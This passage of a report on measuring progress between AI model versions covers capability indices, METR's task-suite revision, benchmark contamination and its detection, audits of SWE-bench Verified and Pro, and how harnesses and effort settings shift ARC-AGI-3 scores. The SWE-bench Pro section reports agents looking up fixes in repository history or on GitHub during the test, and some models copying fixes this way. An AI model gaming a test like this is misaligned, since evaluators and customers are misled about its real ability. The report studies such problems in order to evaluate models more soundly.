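The Epoch Capabilities Index extends this reasoning to a large collection of results, currently from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which Google DeepMind funded and two of its researchers co-wrote, describes the original version. That version used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The fit finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best match those scores.

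The slopes matter because the same gain in score reflects a larger gain on the index for some benchmarks than for others. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks with the same estimated difficulty. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML, whose slope is 0.08, and about 13 on ARC-AGI, whose slope is 0.21.

The data determine only relative positions. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, and so would doubling them while halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. These two values have no uncertainty, and the 90% interval for any other model describes its position relative to them. To enter the index, a model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near the floor or ceiling provide little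 information about capability.

Ho and colleagues report that the fit predicts scores fairly well on benchmarks with plenty of data. It has several weaknesses for anyone who wants to compare two versions:

- It gives each model a single number. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A new version that gained in programming and lost in vision could keep the same index, or even rise if nobody had yet run it on the vision tests.

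- It probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models have done well. A model that does well on one of them might then get too much credit until others catch up.

- It uses average scores and not the results for each question, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight. It also assigns each benchmark one fixed difficulty. If the designers replace tasks and keep the name, the fit will treat the easier or harder test as a change in the models, unless Epoch AI enters the revision as a separate benchmark.

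- Many scores come from outside sources that tested models in different scaffolds.

Because the fit estimates everything at once, new results can also change an old model's index even if nobody has retested that model. Index values copied from the website on different dates may therefore be on slightly different scales.

Item response theory also assumes that an answer depends only on the test-taker's ability and the question. NCES, the federal agency responsible for NAEP, notes that this assumption fails when a response depends on where a question appears in the booklet. The formula alone therefore could not have prevented the 1986 error.

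A common scale allows comparisons over longer periods than any single benchmark stays useful. On their original scale, Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. But the same procedure detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that contained none, so the result only modestly supports the faster growth that METR's time horizons show.

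### METR's revision of January 2026

METR had to revise its test while many people were relying on the trend. The January 2026 edition, Time Horizon 1.1, enlarged the task suite from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because descriptions were confusing, scoring contained errors or models could easily cheat. The other 102 tasks, less than half of the new suite, stayed the same. Of the 53 changed tasks, 26 got a new estimate of how long a person needs, which can change a model's time horizon even if its answers stay the same.

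The revision was mainly meant to measure strong models better. It raised the number of tasks that take a person at least 8 hours from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only five of those 31. The upper limit of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

METR re-estimated the time horizon for 14 of the 33 models that had one under the old edition. It left out the others because developers had withdrawn them, they needed a substantially different scaffold, or they had been far from the best at release. The table shows some of the changes, in minutes.

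| Model | Old edition | New edition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Both columns list the same models, so the changes come from the test, the setup and chance. In the old edition, the November version of GPT-4 had a horizon 57% longer than the March version's, but in the new edition the two are practically equal. Someone who compared the March figure from the old edition with the November figure from the new one would conclude that GPT-4's horizon had become a third shorter. The intervals are wide enough that neither edition gives firm evidence of a difference between the two versions.

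The trend became steeper because the estimates for weak early models moved down and those for strong recent ones moved up. The doubling time measured since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the one measured since 2024 fell from 109 to 89. METR describes the first change as 20% faster progress, but a 21% shorter doubling time means a growth rate about 26% higher. The doubling time measured since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR had no new estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and used the old ones in both trend lines.

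The 131 days fall just inside the old interval of 129 to 211. However, as METR points out, that interval allows for drawing an entirely new set of tasks, and the two editions share many tasks. A change of this size is therefore more surprising than the interval suggests.

METR had also replaced the software that runs its tests. It moved from Vivaria, which it had built itself, to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute. If it had simply changed the tasks and the software together, it would have been in the same position as NAEP in 1986. Instead, it ran five models on the old tasks in both systems, and three of them on the new tasks in both systems as well. For those three, there is a time horizon in minutes for every combination:

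| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

Comparing two columns with the same tasks gives the effect of the software, and comparing two with the same software gives the effect of the tasks. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, neither change made much difference. For o3, the new tasks lengthened the horizon by 23% in Vivaria and 53% in Inspect, while changing the software hardly affected the horizon measured on the new tasks. These results support METR's conclusion that the software change explains a relatively small share of the revisions.

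How much each change contributed is less clear for GPT-4o. Changing the software first lowers its time horizon from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, and changing the tasks then lowers it to 5. Changing the tasks first also lowers it to 6, so the software change then accounts for only the last minute. Whichever change comes first gets the larger share of the decline, so there is no unique way to divide it between them.

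METR also compared success rates task by task on the old suite, using a paired test for each of the five models. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria. METR suspects that these two were sensitive to the prompts and other scaffold details, and that Vivaria's happened to suit them better. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 34% longer in Inspect, while o3's was shorter by a smaller percentage, yet METR reports no significant difference in Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rates. A few long tasks can change a time horizon substantially, so the paired success rates are the better guide to whether the software mattered.

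The two models with the largest revisions, GPT-5 and the November version of GPT-4, were not among the five. The conclusion that the new tasks explain most of their changes is therefore inferred from how other models behaved. METR also ran the March version of GPT-4 on the new tasks in Vivaria, but the model was withdrawn before METR could repeat the test in Inspect.

The steeper trend also has more than one possible cause. METR had no rigid rule for choosing the new tasks, so it thinks they probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and that the two editions therefore measure slightly different things. The trend lines since 2023 are also fitted to somewhat different sets of models. METR has published the data for both editions, so anyone can refit the old line using only the models that appear in both, or recalculate the horizons from the 102 unchanged tasks.

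## Contamination and training towards the test

Leaving a test unchanged keeps its scores comparable, but it also gives the tasks more time to enter each new model's training data. Contamination is the presence of test tasks or their solutions in that data. Developers collect much of the data from the web, up to a cutoff date. If a benchmark went online in January 2025, the training data of a version with a December 2024 cutoff can't include it, but the data of a successor with a cutoff a year later may include the tasks, copies of them, and a year of discussion about the answers.

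In the sum from the first section, contamination is part of the instrument term, and it would cancel out if it raised both versions' scores equally. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, ranked 47 public models on four benchmarks, once with the original questions and once with paraphrases. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. But nearly all of the models were newer than the benchmarks, so they had similar chances to train on them. The result is less reassuring for a benchmark published between two versions' training cutoffs.

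Memorisation can also differ sharply between models. *E2E-SWE* (2026) had models build whole programs from a specification and counted how many 12-token stretches of their code also appeared in the public original. Claude Fable 5 exceeded 50% overlap on 30 tasks, Claude Opus 5 on 25, Claude Sonnet 5 on 2, and eight other models on none. Sonnet 5 belongs to the same generation as Opus 5, so factors other than a model's age evidently affect memorisation.

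### Leaks and practice

In a verbatim leak, the plainest kind, the training data contains the task itself along with its answer. In an indirect leak, the training data contains useful facts but not the task, such as release notes that describe the change a programming task requires. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) calls this kind of leak derivative and gives the example of a genomics test that was kept private, but that its designers had built from case reports already published on the web.

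A developer can also train a model on many tasks that resemble the test. This is harder to judge because some of the improvement is real. A model that has practised on thousands of bug reports from GitHub, the main site for sharing open-source code, may well have become better at fixing such bugs. Its higher score is then good evidence that it has improved at that kind of work, but weaker evidence that it has improved at programming in general. The same problem arises when developers train on cases like those in a behavioural test.

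Training directly on a benchmark's answers can raise scores a lot, though not on every benchmark. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers added three copies of six benchmarks to a small model's training examples. Its average score was 53.3%, compared with 42.5% for the same model trained on a similar number of clean examples. The score on one of the six, a mathematics competition, didn't change. Training on 1.2 million clean examples produced an even higher average, 61.2%, so a large gain alone doesn't show that a model was trained on the answers.

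### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is the best-documented case. The human-written fixes for its 500 tasks are public, but the model doesn't see the tests that will grade its patch. OpenAI explained in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) why it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models.

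It took 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. They found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on a particular way of implementing the fix. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentions, so a correct solution that calls it something else fails.

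- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't ask for. One task describes a single mathematical bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

These flaws helped to expose contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description does not explicitly request. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the parameter was probably added around version 4.1 of Django, the web framework. OpenAI attributes this to knowledge of Django's release notes, which would make it an indirect leak.

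A test that requires an unstated detail has little effect on a comparison if every version fails it. If only one version has learned that detail, the test raises only that version's score. The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as the best score had risen in six months. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 31 an earlier version had solved, so we can't tell how much these tasks contributed to the rise.

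OpenAI then tested whether its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview had memorised answers. It gave GPT-5 the task, the official fix and the tests, and let it question each model for up to 15 turns. Another model judged whether the replies contained details that the questions had not supplied. Given a fragment of one task's description, GPT-5.2 produced the exact condition that the fix had added. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of both a task's description and its fix from the task's ID alone.

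The audit is strong evidence that all three models had seen at least some of the tasks or their solutions. But OpenAI picked the 138 tasks because o3 had trouble with them, so the 59.4% can't be applied to all 500. It also deliberately chose non-reasoning models to question, and the three differed in ability. The published examples show that the models recalled particular tasks, but not how many tasks each model could recall or how many points this added to its score. The data therefore don't establish OpenAI's claim that gains on the benchmark "no longer reflect meaningful improvements" in real programming, since a model could remember some fixes and also have become much better at programming.

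### What each detection method can miss

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how widespread recall is on the same benchmark. They gave each model a task's ID and a few fragments of its description, then gradually revealed more. After each round, human experts checked whether the model had produced specific details it had not yet been given. Every model they tested showed clear signs of a leak on more than 65% of the tasks, and on more than 18% it could recall part of the actual fix or the tests.

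A probe of this kind needs a baseline, because a model can often guess the answer without having memorised it. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites earlier work in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time for the benchmark's tasks, but also up to 53% of the time for material outside it. Only the difference points to memorisation. Probes that require an exact quotation can instead miss memorisation. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 showed partial recall on 76.6% of a sample of academic questions and exact recall on none.

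Testers can also compare a model's submitted answers with the official ones. Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos Preview, according to *SWE-bench*, an online summary of the model's system card. A Claude model estimated the probability that each patch came from memory, ignoring overlap that any competent programmer would produce. If a task looked memorised for any model, Anthropic removed it from every model's score so that all models were compared on the same tasks. Mythos Preview kept its lead however strict the filter was. The method works best when a model copies, because if a model has memorised only which file contains the bug and writes its own repair, the patch may contain nothing distinctive to flag.

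Another approach is to compare a model's results on tasks from before and after its training cutoff. This needs no access to the training data, but the older and newer tasks may differ in difficulty. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro did 14.4% better on competition problems from before its cutoff than on later ones. Every model did better on older International Mathematical Olympiad problems, but the effect was mixed or reversed for some other competitions. The cutoff was also so recent that only a fifth of the problems postdated it.

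A test may also be contaminated even if scores don't drop after the cutoff. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of question made from the same collection of dated research papers. On questions that blanked out words in the abstracts, six models scored 0.7 to 5.3 points lower for papers published after their cutoffs. On multi-step problems that a model had made from theorems, the drop disappeared, and eight models scored 2.2 points higher on average for the newer papers. Rewriting the problems of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark known for such a drop, also removed it. The models may have been trained on the older papers used for both kinds of question, but rewording the material made that training less useful.

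Comparing groups of models by cutoff is even riskier, because newer models are usually also more capable. Xiao and Cheng tried it with 12 models and found that 9 of 11 benchmarks had no model old enough to serve as a clean reference. With 69 models, the sign of their estimate for one mathematics benchmark depended on how they weighted the questions.

A parallel test gets around this by giving every model both the old tasks and fresh ones that resemble them. Xiao and Cheng checked how well paraphrases work as the fresh tasks, using small Llama 2 models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. These models scored 18.7 points higher on the original wording than on the paraphrase, after subtracting the same gap for a clean model. Models trained only on the benchmark's official practice questions showed no such gap. The subtraction was essential for HellaSwag, a test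 of choosing plausible endings, because paraphrasing made the questions harder and even clean models scored about 21 points lower.

Paraphrased questions failed completely to detect contamination when the paraphrases had also leaked. The affected models scored 9.1 points lower on the original wording than on the paraphrases, so they appeared uncontaminated. Newly written questions revealed the contamination, with a gap of 33.4 points.

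The last option is to keep the tasks private, which prevents ordinary copying but can't undo a derivative leak. The tasks also aren't fully private if the tester sends them to a closed model, because they pass through the developer's servers. And outsiders can't check the graders, which is a serious loss because engineers found problems with the graders when they inspected SWE-bench Verified.

### Old tasks against fresh ones

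Suppose versions A and B both take an old benchmark and a set of similar tasks that somebody wrote after B's training ended.

| | Version A | Version B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 60% | 75% | 15 points |
| Fresh tasks | 55% | 62% | 7 points |

A difference-in-differences estimate subtracts one gain from the other:

(75 − 60) − (62 − 55) = 8 points.

B is 7 points better on tasks that neither version can have seen. The other 8 points of its gain on the old test may come from contamination, but the subtraction doesn't prove it, because it assumes that an uncontaminated B would have gained equally on both sets.

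That assumption fails if the fresh tasks are much harder. Going from 60% to 75% doubles the odds of success. If A solves only 5% of the fresh tasks, doubling the odds would take B to about 9.5%, so 10.5 points of the 15-point gain would look suspect even if nothing had leaked. In the example, the two sets are close in difficulty, and doubling the odds would have taken B from 55% to 71%. B reached only 62%, so the smaller percentage-point gains expected on harder tasks can't explain the shortfall.

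The two sets may also require different skills. If the old tasks are all in Python and the fresh ones are in several languages, a version that improved mainly in Python will look contaminated. Practice on similar tasks, in contrast, raises the score on both sets, so it looks like real improvement. Detecting it requires tasks in a different form. If version A had also seen the old tasks, the estimate covers only the extra help that B got. That is the right quantity for comparing the versions, but it understates how much B's own score is inflated.

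Chance matters more here than in an ordinary comparison, because the difference between the two gains includes the errors of both. Suppose there are 500 old tasks and 100 fresh ones, and a quarter of the results flip between versions. The standard error of the 8-point difference is then about 5.4 points, and the 95% interval runs from −2.6 to 18.6. With 500 fresh tasks, the interval would run from about 2 to 14.

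Chen, Yang and colleagues made a similar comparison between each model's results on ordinary code and on disguised code. They renamed files, classes and functions, changed the order of definitions, rewrote code near the bug and reworded the task, without changing what the program did. Scores on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points across four models. GPT-5.4-mini's score fell from 46.8% to 35.6%, but on 110 tasks written after its release, it scored 17.27% both with and without the disguise.

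Disguising the code lowered the score by 11.2 points on old tasks and not at all on fresh ones, which suggests that the disguise had not simply made the work harder. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the fresh tasks were so difficult. If the disguise had cut the odds of success on them by the same proportion, the score would have dropped by less than 6 points, or about six tasks, and chance could have hidden much of that. The number of actions is stronger evidence, since GPT-5.4-mini took 76% more actions with the disguised code on the old tasks and only 8% more on the fresh ones.

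Memorized answers may not account for all of the points lost on the old tasks. Renaming lowered scores the most, and renaming everything in Django would also slow down an engineer who knew it well. Familiarity with a popular library is useful in real work, so part of the 11.2 points is legitimate skill.

Disguising the tasks can even reverse a comparison between models. GPT-5.4-mini scored 2.2 points higher than GPT-5.1 on the ordinary tasks but 0.6 points lower on the disguised ones. Both gaps are small enough to be chance, and a "mini" model is not a straightforward successor to GPT-5.1, but the apparent 2-point improvement showed up only on the familiar version of the code.

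### New questions every season

Questions about the future are the hardest to leak, since nobody knows the answers when the models make their predictions. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which AI bots predict events such as quarterly car deliveries, and it writes new questions each season. Easier questions would make the bots look better, so Metaculus also gives some of the questions to ten professional forecasters and compares their combined forecast with that of the ten best bots. The professionals serve as the unchanged reference for comparing seasons.

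*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero means the two teams did equally well.

| Season | Bots' score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The gap between pros and bots fell from 20 points to 0.26 in about a year. Based on the intervals in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), the change from Q2 2025 to spring 2026 was about four standard errors, which is too large to be chance. The further change to summer 2026 is well within the noise (p = 0.784), and so is the remaining gap (p = 0.935). That last p-value implies an interval of about 6 points on either side, so the bots may have caught up completely or may still be some way behind.

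Contamination can't explain this improvement, but it isn't purely an improvement in models. The competitors also build their own scaffolds and choose their own news sources, and the ten best bots are a different group each season. The comparison also depends on the reference group being equally good every season. If that group had a poor season, the bots would appear to improve.

Metaculus removes some of these differences by running its own bots, which give many models the same prompt. In spring 2026, its GPT-5.1 bot averaged 11.3 points against the other in-house bots and its GPT-5.2 bot averaged 8.6. The intervals, 7.2 to 15.5 and 5.1 to 12.1, overlap heavily, so the lower score doesn't establish a regression. Clean questions take time to produce, and a season yields only a few hundred, so a 20-point change is much easier to detect than a 3-point one.

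Comparing dates can also expose contamination in forecasting tests that reuse past questions. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), models were 5 to 26 points more accurate on events from before their training cutoffs. Their ranking on all 208 questions correlated only loosely (0.53) with their ranking on the 94 uncontaminated ones, although using so few questions would change the ranking somewhat anyway.

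### The move to SWE-bench Pro

In its February audit, OpenAI recommended that developers report SWE-bench Pro instead. According to its abstract, *SWE-Bench Pro* has 1,865 problems from 41 repositories, some of them private. The public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages. OpenAI had also run its recall probe on SWE-bench Pro and found rarer and milder leaks, with no model able to reproduce a complete fix word for word.

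The old benchmark had flawed tests as well as contamination, and the new one's tests were no better. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post from the day after OpenAI's recommendation, describes an audit of 100 random tasks in which many tests barely checked the requested feature. In one project, a programmer had mistakenly made "is not one of" behave like "is one of" and later corrected it. The benchmark kept the tests from before the correction, so they fail any model that implements "is not one of" correctly.

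Models could also look up the answers during the test. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), describes how agents with ordinary command-line access could search the project's stored history for the later fix or download it from GitHub. CAIS hid the history and blocked the site, but warned that stronger models might find other routes. If the newer version is more resourceful, looking up answers biases a comparison in the same direction as contamination, though it is not contamination because the training data plays no part in it. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, dropped the benchmark in June after finding that some models had copied fixes this way, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

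Datacurve, the company behind a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, ran another audit. It had a language model judge whether each patch for 30 random tasks solved the problem. SWE-bench Pro's tests had accepted 8.5% of the wrong patches and rejected 24% of the correct ones, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. For DeepSWE, the rates were 0.3% and 1.1%. Datacurve had an obvious interest in the result, which is based on few tasks and an automated judge.

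OpenAI, which had no rival benchmark to promote, reached a similar verdict in its July audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. Investigating agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. The main faults were tests that demanded unstated details, descriptions that omitted requirements or were misleading, and tests too weak to reject incomplete work. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

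The best score on those 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Weak tests were the main fault in 4.1% of the tasks by the agents' count and 9.4% by the engineers'. The other faults, in 23% to 25% of the tasks, tend to make correct work fail. A model that failed all of those tasks could score at most about 77%, so the top model must have passed some of them. It may have guessed the missing details, remembered them or looked them up, and OpenAI's audit doesn't establish which. Even so, a 57-point rise is far too large for these faults to explain without a great deal of real improvement.

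Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index, and that change alone raised the score of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, from 65 to 76. Epoch AI notes that DeepSWE's 113 tasks are original and that nobody has submitted their solutions to the projects they concern. The agents work without internet access, and hand-written graders check what the code does instead of how it does it. This deals with most of the faults of the older benchmarks, but having so few tasks makes the results less precise. If 20% of the results flip between two versions, a single run on 113 tasks can reliably detect only a change of about 12 points. The public leaderboard runs every configuration four times, which helps, but confirming a 3-point improvement would still take more tasks than DeepSWE has.

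## Prompts, scaffolds and effort settings

The same model weights can get very different scores, even with fresh tasks and sound graders. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored from 17.5% to 99.9% on the same set of games, depending on two choices in the setup.

The games belong to ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation. A model receives each frame as a grid and has to work out how to play without being told the rules or the goal. The score compares the number of actions it needs on each level with the median for people who completed that level. A model gets 100% if it finishes every level in no more actions than the median.

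### How each part moves the score

ARC Prize's standard harness shows a model its past moves and any notes it chose to write, but discards its private reasoning after every action. Once the history exceeds 175,000 characters, the harness also drops the oldest messages. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the effect of changing both rules for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of dropping old messages, used compaction, which summarises the older part of a conversation. The score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens because it no longer had to work out each game again at every move.

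Programming tools can add even more. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness called Schema, which has the model write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against its observations, and use the program to plan. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the same public games.

Part of that score comes from extra attempts. Zeng and colleagues used a higher effort setting to rerun every game that scored below 80 and kept the better result, so a rerun could raise a game's score but not lower it. If a model has a 60% chance of solving each task on each independent attempt, its average score is 60% with one attempt and 84% (1 − 0.4²) with the better of two. Zeng and colleagues' other headline figure, 98.98%, came from running Claude Opus 4.8 first and then Claude Fable 5 on the games where Opus did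 badly, so it is not a score for either model alone.

The wording of the prompt can also affect scores. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize reworded its default prompt when it tested Opus 4.8, explicitly inviting the model to write notes for later turns. This could help a model a lot if it previously replied with only a move and so carried no notes forward, but a model that already took notes would gain little. Results from before and after the change are therefore not strictly comparable, even though the games are the same.

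Limits on time, tokens or money can cut a model off before it finishes. Verma's 256-token limit cut off more than half of one model's answers. The Opus 4.8 test cost more than ARC Prize's limit of $10,000, and ARC Prize said it would set a maximum cost for each game. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* counts tasks that a model doesn't complete as incorrect. Under such a limit, a new version that is slower or more expensive than the last can lose points on games it would eventually have solved.

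The effort setting can have a large effect on a model's results or almost none. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's results at six effort settings in two harnesses. The second, the provider adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations, much as OpenAI had done for Sol.

| Effort setting | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
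|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

Changing the effort setting moved the score by up to 45 points in the standard harness, but by only about 3 in the adapter. The model scored higher in the adapter with no reasoning than in the standard harness at maximum effort. More effort does not always help. In the standard harness, the model scored 18 points lower at "low" than at "none", and ARC Prize does not explain why.

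### Memory and processors

The scores of agents that write and run code also depend on the machine they run on. Anthropic measured this in *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), using Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that an agent carries out through a command line. Each task comes with a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic ran the same Claude model in the same harness under six configurations, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit. The score was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with strict enforcement (p < 0.01).

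Up to about three times the recommended amount, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes. The share of attempts that failed because of the infrastructure fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score changed by no more than chance could explain, since many of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, infrastructure failures fell by only another 1.6 points, while the score rose by almost 4 points. The model was now solving tasks by methods that the tighter limits had ruled out, such as installing large software packages or running tests that need a lot of memory.

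Anthropic then varied the available memory on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each. Raising the memory to five times the baseline increased the score by only 1.54 points, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the tasks. Still, Anthropic advised readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the testers had documented and matched the computing resources.

Running both versions on identical machines removes one source of unfairness, but the choice of machine can still favour one version. A tight memory limit favours a version that writes lean code over one that starts by installing a large toolkit, and a generous limit does the reverse.

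### The crossed design

Suppose a developer releases a new model and a new scaffold together. The old model in the old scaffold scored 50%, and the new model in the new scaffold scores 64%. Those two results can't show how much of the 14-point gain comes from the model. To find out, a tester would also run the old model in the new scaffold and the new model in the old one.

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold | Effect of scaffold |
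|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | 58% | +8 |
| New model | 56% | 64% | +8 |
| Effect of model | +6 | +6 | |

This is a crossed design, the same kind METR used when it replaced its evaluation software. The new model adds 6 points in either scaffold, and the new scaffold adds 8 points with either model, so 6 points of the 14-point headline gain come from the model.

Now change a single number, the new model's score in the old scaffold, from 56% to 48%.

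| | Old scaffold | New scaffold | Effect of scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | 58% | +8 |
| New model | 48% | 64% | +16 |
| Effect of model | −2 | +6 | |

The headline gain is still 14 points. But a customer who switches to the new model and keeps the old scaffold will see scores fall by 2 points, while one who already uses the new scaffold will see them rise by 6. Whether the model improved or regressed therefore depends on the scaffold. The difference between the two effects, 6 − (−2) = 8 points, is called the interaction.

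As in METR's comparison, the split of the 14 points then depends on which change comes first. If the customer changes the model first, the model accounts for −2 points and the scaffold for 16. If the customer changes the scaffold first, the model accounts for 6 points and the scaffold for 8. Averaging the two orders gives 2 points to the model and 12 to the scaffold, but no customer would gain 2 points by switching models. Publishing all four scores is more useful.

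Chance affects the interaction more than either comparison alone. Suppose the benchmark has 500 tasks and the two models get different results on 20% of them in each scaffold. The standard error of each model effect is 2 points. If the errors in the two scaffolds are unrelated, the standard error of the interaction is about 2.8 points. An interaction of 8 points is almost three standard errors, so the tester would have good evidence that the new model's advantage depends on the scaffold. The evidence that the new model does worse in the old scaffold would be only weak.

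Often nobody tests the old model in the new scaffold. A developer launching a new scaffold can easily do this before withdrawing the old model.

### GPT-6 Astra's 92-point gain

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported that the model had saturated ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6, released two months earlier. GPT-6 Astra was tested with the provider adapter and GPT-5.6 with the standard harness, so the 92-point difference may not come entirely from the model.

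To fill in the table, we need Sol's score in the adapter. A commenter in kibae's Hacker News thread *GPT-6 Astra* quoted OpenAI as putting this score "in the ballpark of ~30%" on its launch page. The commenter called the scorecard misleading because it still showed 7.8% for Sol beside 99.9% for Astra.

| | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Effect of harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | about 30% (estimate) | about +22 |
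| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | +37 |
| Effect of model | +55 | about +70 | |

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is right that the same weights scored 62.7% in the benchmark's own software, but the harness accounts for only 22 to 37 points of the 92-point gain, depending on which change is counted first. Either way, most of the gain comes from the model, even if OpenAI's estimate for Sol is off by 10 points.

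By November, several companies' models had results in both harnesses. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports most of the figures below. The adapter score for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's list, which gives one result per release. That result was presumably obtained with the adapter, because it is far above the model's standard score.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
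| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the score rose by 7.6 points in the standard harness and by 0.1 in the adapter. The 0.1-point gain is not evidence that progress stopped, because the older model had already reached the ceiling in the adapter. The 7.6-point gain is only modest evidence of progress. The semi-private set behind these scores had 55 games when ARC Prize tested Opus 4.8. With 55 games, the standard error of the difference could be as large as 9 points if one treats the two runs as independent. Comparing the two models game by game would probably reduce that error.

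The order of the models also depends on the harness. Claude Fable 5.2 leads by 11 points in the standard harness, while GPT-6.2 Astra leads by 2.3 in the adapter, which is little more than one game is worth. The standard column therefore separates these models better, although the adapter column is closer to what customers can get.

### The same setup or the best setup

Testers disagree about whether a fair comparison uses the same setup for every model or gives each model the setup that suits it best.

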